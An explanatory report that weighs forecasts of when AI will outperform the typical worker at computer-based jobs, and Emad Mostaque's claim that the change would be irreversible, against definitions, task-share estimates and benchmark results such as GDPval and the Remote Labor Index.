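# When AI will outperform the typical person at computer-based work, and whether that would be irreversible

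## What would it mean for AI to outperform the typical person at computer-based work?

Computer-based work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a screen, a keyboard and a network connection, such as bookkeeping, programming or translation. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work, and several forecasters expect it to do most of it better than the typical person within a few years. This report calls that point the crossing. Some of these forecasters also say the change would be irreversible. Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, combined the two claims in August 2025 under the name "thousand-day window". Both claims depend on what "better than the typical person" means, and people who disagree about dates often mean different things by it.

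Most of the systems under discussion are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools, rather than giving a single answer. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) reports that since 2025, publicly available agents have been able to run programs, look things up online, control a computer's desktop, handle files and work toward one goal for hours. These agents have no physical body. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says AI might automate a large share of office work well before it reaches physical jobs, because robotics is progressing slowly.

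### How much work is at stake

The best-known estimate comes from a pandemic-era paper, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which sorted nearly 1,000 US occupations into those that people can do entirely from home and those that they cannot. It used fifteen conditions from two surveys of workers in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and any one condition was enough to rule an occupation out. For example, an occupation failed if its average worker used email less than once a month, if most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if handling and moving objects was very important. The occupations that remained made up 37% of US jobs and, because those jobs pay better than the rest, about 46% of wages, assuming all occupations involve the same hours. All computing jobs and 97% of legal jobs passed, compared with 5% of jobs for healthcare practitioners and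 none in construction. Poorer countries have a smaller share of these jobs, with under 25% in Mexico and Turkey compared with over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Working from home is not quite the same as working through a screen, though, and the method is rough. Dingel and Neiman looked only for features that make home working impossible, not those that make it hard, so they call their figure an upper bound. It includes 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers, and without them it falls by about six percentage points. When they also judged occupations by hand, they found that their survey rules had wrongly classed childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home, and travel agents and telephone operators as unable to.

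A bigger limitation is that Dingel and Neiman sorted whole occupations, which leaves out a nurse's record-keeping and includes all of a teacher's hours in front of a class. Epoch AI instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label each task in O*NET by whether someone could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. About 34% of tasks qualified, which is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37%, but only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. Counting just the top three tasks raised that share only to 18%. Epoch AI suggests that the 37% is higher because the pandemic lowered standards, so that people accepted a video call with a doctor when the clinic was shut. Part of the gap may also come from weighting, since Dingel and Neiman weighted occupations by the number of people in them and the 13% is unweighted. The task labels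 also come from a language model, and only a small sample was checked by hand. Still, if these figures are roughly right, about a third of tasks can be done remotely on a computer, and relatively few jobs consist entirely of such tasks. An AI that could do all of those tasks would therefore change many more jobs than it could take over completely.

### The typical adult and the typical worker

The "typical person" could mean the median adult, who has no training in most computer-based work, or the median worker already employed to do a given task.

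Suppose a small firm needs its accounts reconciled, which means matching its own records against the bank's. Only 10 of 100 randomly chosen adults can do this, compared with 90 of 100 bookkeepers. An AI that succeeds 60% of the time does better than the typical adult, who cannot do the task, but worse than the typical bookkeeper. It would be true that AI reconciles accounts better than the typical person, yet the firm would still have good reason to keep its bookkeeper.

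Employers hire from the pool of bookkeepers, so the typical worker is the more useful standard for questions about jobs. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) argued on similar grounds for comparing AI with experts rather than laypeople. He wrote that most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is neither well defined nor particularly relevant. Comparing AI with the untrained adult in the example also ignores that she could learn bookkeeping in some months. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in abilities including learning on the job and flexible long-term memory.

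Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, have set many standards between these two and beyond them. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) ranks definitions from matching the average human on most reasoning tasks, through doing anything the average human can do on a computer, to doing anything that any human can do, which in effect means matching the cleverest. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that no human has expert-level ability at everything; only a large group of top experts would have it between them.

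Whether AI already outperforms the typical person at computer-based work depends on how high the bar is set. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, summarises "Emerging", the lowest of the five levels on Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, as matching unskilled people. Benjamin Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the scale's creators think AI has reached that level but not the "competent" one.

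### Tasks, jobs and cost

Errors in one task can carry over into the next, so performance on single tasks can overstate performance on a whole job. Suppose the bookkeeper's month consists of ten linked tasks and the AI has improved to 95% on each of them. If its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it has about a 60% chance of finishing the month without a mistake (0.95^10). It would now outperform the typical bookkeeper on the single task but might well still do the whole job worse than she does.

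Real jobs also include work that nobody has written down as a task, such as finding out which client never sends receipts. People disagree about how much this matters, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Tests of messy work are still unusual one-off experiments, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

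Whether a firm uses an AI depends on cost as well as quality. Suppose a reconciliation takes the bookkeeper two hours, and checking the AI's version takes her half an hour. Four times in ten she finds it wrong and redoes the whole thing. She then spends 1.3 hours on average (0.5 plus 0.4 times 2), so the firm saves 42 minutes per reconciliation, less the cost of running the AI, even though the AI is worse at the task than she is. Conversely, the firm won't use an AI that is better than she is but costs more than her wage. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, includes cost in its definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" means that they can do the same for every occupation. Most other definitions leave cost out. Ngo does so deliberately, because he expects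 that once an AI can do a task, it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it.

### Where the common definitions fall

Ngo's own proposal replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. The time limit applies only to the humans. A one-second AGI would beat them at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-minute AGI would beat them at looking up facts or blurring part of a photo in an editing program. A one-hour AGI would do better at taking exams, writing short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion. A one-day AGI would be better at developing new apps and negotiating business deals, a one-month AGI at founding companies and supervising large projects, and a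 one-year AGI at basically everything. AI could therefore win at most white-collar tasks well before it could do most white-collar jobs, since people do those jobs for months and years.

The term "drop-in remote worker", popularized in 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, means an AI agent that a company could take on like a new remote employee, with the same accounts, messages from colleagues and vague instructions. It sets a standard for whole jobs that is close to what the typical worker does and hard to meet. The standard can also mislead, because a firm could break a role into pieces and give most of them to software that falls well short of it, so a good deal of work could be automated before any drop-in worker existed.

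The blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He doesn't specify how well the AI must do them, though the natural reading is as well as a typical worker.

OpenAI's definition, from its 2018 charter, is the loosest of the four: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." It does not specify which humans, or how to measure "most". If wages measure value and computer-based work earns at most Dingel and Neiman's 46% of US wages, an AI that did all of that work and nothing else would still fall short. The work people are paid for also changes over time. More than half of England's workers once farmed. Machines have since taken over much of that labour, but they don't outperform people at most economically valuable work, because people moved to other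 jobs. An AI could therefore meet the definition for today's jobs long before it meets it for the jobs people have by then.

| Definition | Compared with | Unit | How much | Cost | Able or in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's t-AGI | Most experts, given time *t* | Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Set aside | Able |
| Drop-in remote worker | A competent remote employee | Whole jobs | Not fixed | Not stated | Able |
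| 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Astral Codex Ten) | Not stated; typical worker implied | Whole jobs | 90% | Not stated | Able |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | "Work" | Most, by economic value | Not stated | Able, on the usual reading |

Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, saying that the model could not yet, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. She attributed the disagreement to people interpreting phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways.

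She later argued in Planned Obsolescence that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, meaning the wait until the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Her own guesses are an example. She grades the automation of a sector by what would happen if all its people stopped work. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep producing something by itself. At "parity", the sector would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people. At "supremacy", output would rise once the people left. For AI research, she expects adequacy within the next couple of years, thinks another couple could bring parity, and puts supremacy within a year after that. If each "couple" means two, her forecast is a wait of two, four or five years, depending on the definition. Three extra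 years matter much less to someone who expects to wait thirty, so the effect is largest for short forecasts.

### Able to do the work, or doing it

Every definition in the table concerns capability, meaning what AI can do. Adoption, meaning organisations' use of AI, can lag behind capability by years.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño add a step between the two. An AI may assist with a task that a person is still responsible for, or the person may delegate the task to it. A language model can speed up a radiologist's report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign the report. To estimate how much work could be delegated in 2026, they had two language models rate all 18,796 task statements in O*NET on a four-step scale, from no meaningful role for an agent to full delegation, where the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. They weighted the ratings by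 employment in 146 countries. By this estimate, workers could delegate at least part of the task for 35.2% of the world's working time, and the whole task for 2.5%. Four barriers prevent full delegation: the need for physical presence, a law or licence that requires a human to answer for the work, trust that depends on meeting in person, and systems or places that an agent could not normally reach.

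A blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed closely with the models' ratings (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But both the people and the models judged written descriptions, and nobody ran an agent on the tasks. The 2.5% is an informed opinion about capability and does not account for employers' habits and choices.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses "diffusion gap" to mean the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He compares it with the spread of the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI has spread faster so far, and a capable enough AI could install itself, which used to take an IT department. Regulation could slow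 adoption, and it accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a gap longer than ten years. Alexander admits that these estimates are hunches. Under them, someone can expect capable AI in 2031 but not expect more than half of jobs to be automated until the late 2030s, which is the scenario Alexander thinks most likely.

The gap between capability and adoption may vary by industry. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that widespread adoption would trail capability by more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and already automating its own research as fast as it can.

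## Who says the crossing is near, and who says it cannot be undone?

Many people in the AI industry expect AI to overtake the typical worker at most computer-based work within a few years, but few also claim that nobody could undo it. Mostaque (2025) makes both claims in *The Last Economy*, published on 22 August. The dates for two of the short-term forecasts he made a few weeks later have already passed.

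### Mostaque's case for a final change

Mostaque, a hedge fund manager before he went into AI, describes economic history as a series of "inversions", in which the main source of wealth changes. In *The Intelligence Inversion*, the book's first chapter, he argues that labour and factories displaced land from about 1750, that capital displaced labour in the second half of the twentieth century, and that networks began to displace physical capital around 2000. His example of the third change is Instagram, which had thirteen employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He dates the fourth, the "intelligence inversion", to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He argues that intelligence had until then been a kind of labour that only people could supply, and that it is now a kind of capital that its owners can copy as often as they like.

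Mostaque calls this inversion final. When machines took over manual work, people moved into work that relied on their minds, but if AI does that work too, he sees "nowhere left to pivot". He doesn't expect creative or caring jobs to be safe, because he believes AI is already attracting listeners and therapy patients. He expects jobs supervising AI to be temporary, since AI systems already train other AI systems. He also argues that people can't easily compete by accepting lower pay, because they need food, sleep and housing, while AI needs only electricity, a difference he calls the "metabolic rift".

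He has since weakened this argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World*, he said that for many kinds of work nothing could replace a human for at least another ten years, because manufacturers can't build enough robots. If so, people who lost office jobs could move into that work for at least a decade, though perhaps not at the same pay.

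Mostaque also claims that for a growing majority of cognitive tasks, a human's economic value is negative. In the book he argues from cost, since employing an office worker means paying for a salary, benefits, a desk and a manager, while using an AI means paying for usage fees and electricity. He notes that in early 2023 a typical US writer earned about $35 an hour, and GPT-4 could produce a 750-word draft for about six cents. But this shows only that the person costs more. Suppose the bookkeeper in the earlier example costs $60 per reconciliation and an AI does it equally well for $1. The firm loses $59 by choosing her, but her reconciliation is still worth the $1 that the firm would otherwise pay for it.

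He gave Bilyeu a better argument. On a team of AIs that check each other's work, a person would be the weakest member, and her mistakes would make the result worse, so her contribution would have negative value. But this assumes that AI has already overtaken the typical worker by so much that she no longer catches errors it misses. In the earlier example, she corrected the four reconciliations in ten that the AI got wrong.

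### The thousand days

In *The Thousand-Day Window*, the introduction to his book, Mostaque defines the window as the period in which the change "becomes irreversible" and calls it a "deadline for meaningful choice". He compares what comes afterwards to water that has boiled. He estimates the window at roughly a thousand days, possibly 800 or 1,200, but certainly not 10,000. Counted from publication, a thousand days end on 18 May 2028, while 800 days end on 31 October 2027 and 1,200 on 4 December 2028. These dates are approximate because he also writes that the clock started before the reader opened the book, and he gives no starting date.

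He thinks there are only three stable outcomes. The one he expects by default is "Digital Feudalism", in which a handful of corporations control AI and everyone else lives on a basic income. In the "Great Fragmentation", each country builds and guards its own AI. In "Human Symbiosis", which he wants, people redesign the economy so that AI supports them instead of replacing them. So the deadline seems to be more for choosing between these outcomes than for keeping today's economy, which he told Bilyeu would inevitably break down. In the same answer, he said the breakdown could take three years or ten. Ten years is about three times the longest period he allows in the book.

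Mostaque's basis for the thousand days is unclear. He attributes the figure to the exponential curves of AI capability, cost and adoption, but his book's introduction doesn't include a calculation. He gave Bilyeu a simpler explanation: ChatGPT had come out about a thousand days earlier, so he asked what the next thousand would bring. (The book appeared 996 days after ChatGPT.) That is a sensible way to think about the pace of change, but it gives little reason to expect something irreversible by a particular date.

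He gave Bilyeu several reasons why the change would last, besides the lack of other work to move into. He expects companies to lay people off in a recession and then "never rehire", and power to go to whoever has the most AI chips. He also expects AI companies to spend their revenue on more computing power and never report a profit, which would leave governments little to tax, and he reckons that even a poverty-level basic income would cost more than the US now collects. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a company might be able to rehire people but see no reason to, while a government that wanted to reverse the change might be unable to pay for it.

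### How his shorter forecasts turned out

In the interview, published on 16 September 2025, Mostaque said that in about six months AI would be able to do "a better job than you can in almost all jobs" done with a keyboard, video and mouse. "You" refers to someone who already has such a job, so he was comparing AI with the typical worker. He was forecasting what AI could do, not how many firms would use it. The six months ended in mid-March 2026.

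It was wrong, as AI agents were still failing most of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of computer-based work. By then, Mostaque had a later date in mind. In the first half of 2026, he told Shapira in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It* that almost all cognitive work would be economically irrelevant "a couple of years from now". He expected economic disruption to begin that year and to be everywhere within roughly two years. He thought Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had become competent only a few months before the interview.

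A survey of Claude users also suggests that Mostaque was wrong about March. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026), Anthropic reported in June that just over a third of the users it surveyed expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within 12 months. If Mostaque had been right, most of those with computer-based jobs should have thought that it already could. But people tend to underestimate how replaceable their own jobs are, so the survey is weaker evidence than a test of the AI itself.

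He also told Bilyeu that in probably a year, companies would be able to use AI workers that nobody could tell from a human on Zoom and that could "do just about anything". In the same month, he told Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, in *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs* that such workers were six months to a year away and would cost between a few pennies and a dollar an hour. The one-year deadline passed in mid-September 2026.

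Mostaque's prediction is hard to score because he didn't specify how long the call would last or how hard the other person would try to find out whether they were talking to an AI. An AI with a realistic face and voice might fool a stranger for five minutes but not a colleague who meets it every day for a month. A fair test would have people work for several weeks with colleagues, some of them AI, and then guess which were which. It would also have to check whether the AI did the job well, since Mostaque was also predicting that AI workers would be capable.

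He also told Labenz that by 2026 his company's medical model would be better than any doctor and would run on any smartphone. That deadline is the end of the year. He said the existing version already outperformed human doctors, but that his team didn't think it was good enough yet. Evidently he distinguishes between beating professionals on a test and being ready to do their work. His six-month forecast for office jobs would have been more believable if he had made the same distinction there.

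Mostaque's March date turned out to be too early, and he based his 2028 date on the same impression of how fast AI is moving. That is a reason to give the 2028 date less weight, though it could still be right, since AI has two more years to improve.

### Others who expect it soon

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a similar forecast in February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him telling the Financial Times that, for white-collar work done "sitting down at a computer" by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. Fortune (2026) reported this on 13 February, so the predicted date is between February and August 2027.

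By June, Microsoft's AI chief was saying he had meant something milder. In Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, he points out that he had said "tasks", which are only components of jobs. He is right about that. But Mynavi News reports that he also said AI would let people get through their work faster, which is a much weaker claim than full automation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to Mynavi News. Because this is a forecast of job losses, it depends on employers' decisions as well as on what AI can do. It also covers only entry-level workers, who tend to get the simplest tasks. Amodei could therefore be right even if AI still did worse than the typical experienced worker in 2031.

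Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, by which he means an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. That standard is close to the ability of the typical adult rather than the typical worker.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known earlier forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, a deadline that, like those in the later forecasts, hasn't passed yet. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of AI software, and added an allowance for turning chatbots into agents.

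| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI will do | When | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The work of an AI researcher | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Professional researchers |
| Mostaque | August 2025 | Make human thinking uncompetitive, irreversibly | About May 2028 | Typical worker |
| Legg | End of 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 | Typical adult |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | By January 2031 | Junior staff |
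| Suleyman | February 2026 | Fully automate most tasks in computer-based professions | February to August 2027 | Professionals |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | Typical worker, by implication |

Only Mostaque's forecast includes a claim of permanence. The others could all come true in a world where people later changed course.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, comes closest to Mostaque's view. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get jobs*, reports that Khosla expects AI to be capable of 80% of all jobs, including doctors'. Today's five-year-olds will turn 18 around 2039, so Khosla is predicting a change that lasts for their whole working lives. But he describes a future in which labour is free and jobs are optional. That future might last because people liked it, whereas Mostaque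 claims they would be unable to leave it.

Some forecasts in this group are too vague to score. In *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*, Ma (2025) reports that Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, expected AI to become able to "replace many other jobs" in 2026. He would be right whether AI could replace a few more occupations or most of them.

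### The sceptics

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu expects companies to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. According to Mynavi News, the figure comes from an estimate he made about two years earlier that AI would become able to do relatively simple clerical and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of work in the US economy. He expected companies to automate about a quarter of that work, or about 5% of the total, within ten years.

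In October 2026 Suleyman shared this estimate on X and, summarising Acemoglu's argument, called fears of job losses exaggerated. Mynavi News says this doesn't necessarily contradict his February forecast, because Acemoglu distinguishes what AI could automate from what companies will actually automate.

Whether Suleyman and Acemoglu disagree depends on what Suleyman meant in February. By Epoch AI's count, about 34% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely on a computer, so "most" of them would be at least 17% of all tasks. That is close to the 20% that Acemoglu thinks AI could do, although he and Epoch AI measured different things. If Suleyman meant that AI will be able to do those tasks, he and Acemoglu roughly agree on the amount. If he meant that companies will have automated them by August 2027, he expects more than three times as much automation as Acemoglu does, in about a sixth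 of the time.

Acemoglu made his estimate when AI was much weaker, and 20% may now be too low. But even if AI could do all of the 34%, companies would automate only 8.5% of tasks in ten years if they still automated a quarter of what AI could do. Reaching a figure close to the forecasts in the table would require companies to adopt AI much more fully than Acemoglu expects.

Mostaque does believe this. Labenz asked him why some economists expect AI to add as little as half a percentage point to annual growth, and he answered that people are slow to revise their beliefs when something big happens. He cited an MIT study that found 95% of companies' AI projects had failed, and blamed the failures on the previous generation of models, then six months old. He also argued that AI will spread faster than robots because the hardware it needs is already in place. The failed projects may therefore be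 poor evidence about later ones, but he could say the same after every disappointing result, so he needs to specify how much adoption he expects and by when.

In *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (September 2026), Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor objects to Suleyman's picture of office work, pointing out that lawyers attend court hearings and project managers visit sites. She cites a study of Norwegian workers in which meetings took up 12% of working hours and 14% of wage bills, and higher-paying companies devoted more resources to them. People in meetings persuade each other and share unwritten knowledge, and she doubts that AI agents could remove the need for this. She thinks AI could even increase that need, since someone has to decide what to do with everything it produces.

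This is a good objection to the idea that AI will take over whole jobs. It is less effective against Suleyman's claim about tasks, because meetings take up 12% of hours, which leaves 88% for everything else. Court hearings and site visits were never computer-based work. O'Connor also notes that Suleyman didn't make clear whether AI would have done away with this work in 18 months or just be capable of it.

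A Carnegie Endowment paper sorts people in the debate by their answers to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. It puts Amodei, Suleyman, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the economist Anton Korinek among "the alarmed", and Acemoglu and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan among "the patient". Neither question is about whether people could reverse the change, which suggests that Mostaque's second claim is unusual.

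Acemoglu warns that AI, on its present course, could increase inequality and destroy many jobs without raising productivity as much as people hope. But he thinks developers can still change course by building AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, such as software that shows a teacher which topics each pupil finds hard. Mostaque wants something similar. They disagree mostly about how much time is left, since Mostaque thinks the chance to change course ends around 2028.

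### What the forecasters stand to gain

Mostaque's company, Intelligent Internet, is building the kind of AI system he recommends in the book. He is also launching a digital currency called Foundation Coin, and told Bilyeu that he had "gone all in" on his new projects instead of trading the markets. In Intelligent Internet's *The Last Economy*, the post that announced the book, he describes it as the economic part of the company's plan. His products become more attractive as the problem seems more urgent. But in 2023, while running an AI company, he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so he hasn't only said things that help him sell AI.

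Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The Decoder notes that the company has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft gains if customers believe AI will soon do most office tasks, and also if their employees aren't afraid of AI, so both Suleyman's February forecast and his later reassurance suit his employer. Amodei and Legg work for companies that build AI, and Khosla has invested in one.

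The sceptics have interests too, though smaller ones. Acemoglu published his latest explanation of the 5% estimate in a magazine owned by Microsoft AI, and his research team is developing a prototype of the teaching software he recommends. O'Connor admits she may be predisposed to her conclusion, because journalism has always rewarded her for getting away from her desk.

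## How well does AI do computer-based work now?

As of November 2026, AI does most short, clearly described office tasks at least as well as experienced professionals, but it fails most longer projects. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, matched or beat a professional on 85% of the tasks in one test of paid work but on only 6% of the projects in another. Which figure is the better guide to when AI will outperform the typical person depends on what each test required and whom it compared the AI with.

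### Short tasks from professional jobs

The 85% comes from GDPval, which OpenAI describes in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and sales managers, in the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total pay in each industry, as long as at least 60% of their tasks weren't physical. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on real work products such as legal briefs and nursing care plans.

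The AI receives instructions and reference files and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the task writer's own version, without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse. When OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied in just under half of 220 tasks. OpenAI's later figures are 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, according to DevStyleR, and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

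An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost, so its score would be 50% plus half the share of ties. It would score 84.9% only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties. Unless ties are that common, GPT-5.5 is better at these tasks than people with 14 years' experience, who are probably better than the typical worker. OpenAI ran the test on its own models, which is a reason for some caution, but it also ranked a competitor's model first in the original results.

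However, the tasks leave out a lot of what makes office work difficult. OpenAI points out that each one is a single attempt, so the AI never has to revise a brief after a client objects or change its approach when the data looks wrong. Someone has also already decided what needs doing, whereas a real lawyer may have to talk to the client before deciding to write a brief. For the bookkeeper in the earlier example, such a task would be to reconcile a complete set of records, without first having to get the missing bank statement from the client.

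For this reason, a score on self-contained tasks overstates how much of a job AI could take over. If such tasks fill half of the bookkeeper's week and the AI matches her on 85% of them, it matches her for about 42% of the week. The firm could save less time than that, because someone has to prepare the instructions and check the results. OpenAI found that models finished GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts, but it counted only the models' running time and usage fees.

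It is hard to know how much AI has improved at these tasks since April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI now has an internal benchmark, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. The November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

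Comparisons between models suggest a large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes scores from GDPval-AA v2, a variant that uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. In July, Claude Fable 5 was rated about 1,760 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 82% of the time. But it doesn't show how much better or worse Fable 5 is than professionals.

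### Whole freelance projects

The 6% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Most of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, a data company. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, added a few dozen projects from elsewhere, and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

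Evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every project failed in the early rounds, and evaluators who rejected every project would have agreed perfectly.

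The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the rates for three newer models: 6.25% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, including *Import AI 464* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (6 July 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Since 35 successes out of 218 is 16.1% and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, the lower figure probably includes the 22 missing projects. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty from so few projects. If the 240 are a random sample of this kind of work, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 21%.

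Better models probably account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for most of the newer models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The newer models also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The 2025 models might have scored higher with the same help.

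Fable 5's work often looked better than it was. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked convincing at first, but the evaluators found faults in the prongs. Another client wanted a dimensioned floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture made with an image generator.

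In Scale Labs' original tests of AI agents, about 46% of the failed projects were of amateur quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had empty, corrupt or wrongly formatted files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The agents did best at audio work, logos and advertisements, reports and data retrieval.

The mix of projects in the RLI may make AI look worse than it would across all computer-based work. The RLI includes a lot of 3D design, architecture, animation and video, and it leaves out back-end programming because evaluators can't easily inspect the results. Most bookkeepers, for example, never use 3D modelling software. Other choices may make AI look better. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, customer service and other work that involves dealing directly with clients, and they made sure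 that every brief contained all the necessary information, which real clients often fail to provide.

The human standard is also high. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and their finished projects count as correct by definition. If a second freelancer followed the same brief, evaluators would surely reject some of that work, so an AI could equal the typical freelancer with an automation rate well below 100%. The evaluators also know which version the human made, unlike the GDPval graders. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain most of an 84% failure rate, given how basic many of the mistakes were.

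At this success rate, using the AI may not save money. A client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would avoid paying a freelancer 15.8% of the time, saving an average of about $100 per project if the projects it completed were of average price. But each attempt could cost up to $150, and the client would still have to check the result.

### Long tasks for the newest models

The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. Both have since been tested on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis announced on 2 November and hopes will replace GDPval. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, software engineering, finance and law, and allows up to eight hours per task. The agents work in realistic settings, and in the finance tasks they have to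 find what they need among thousands of files. Opus 5.5 scored highest, at only 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%.

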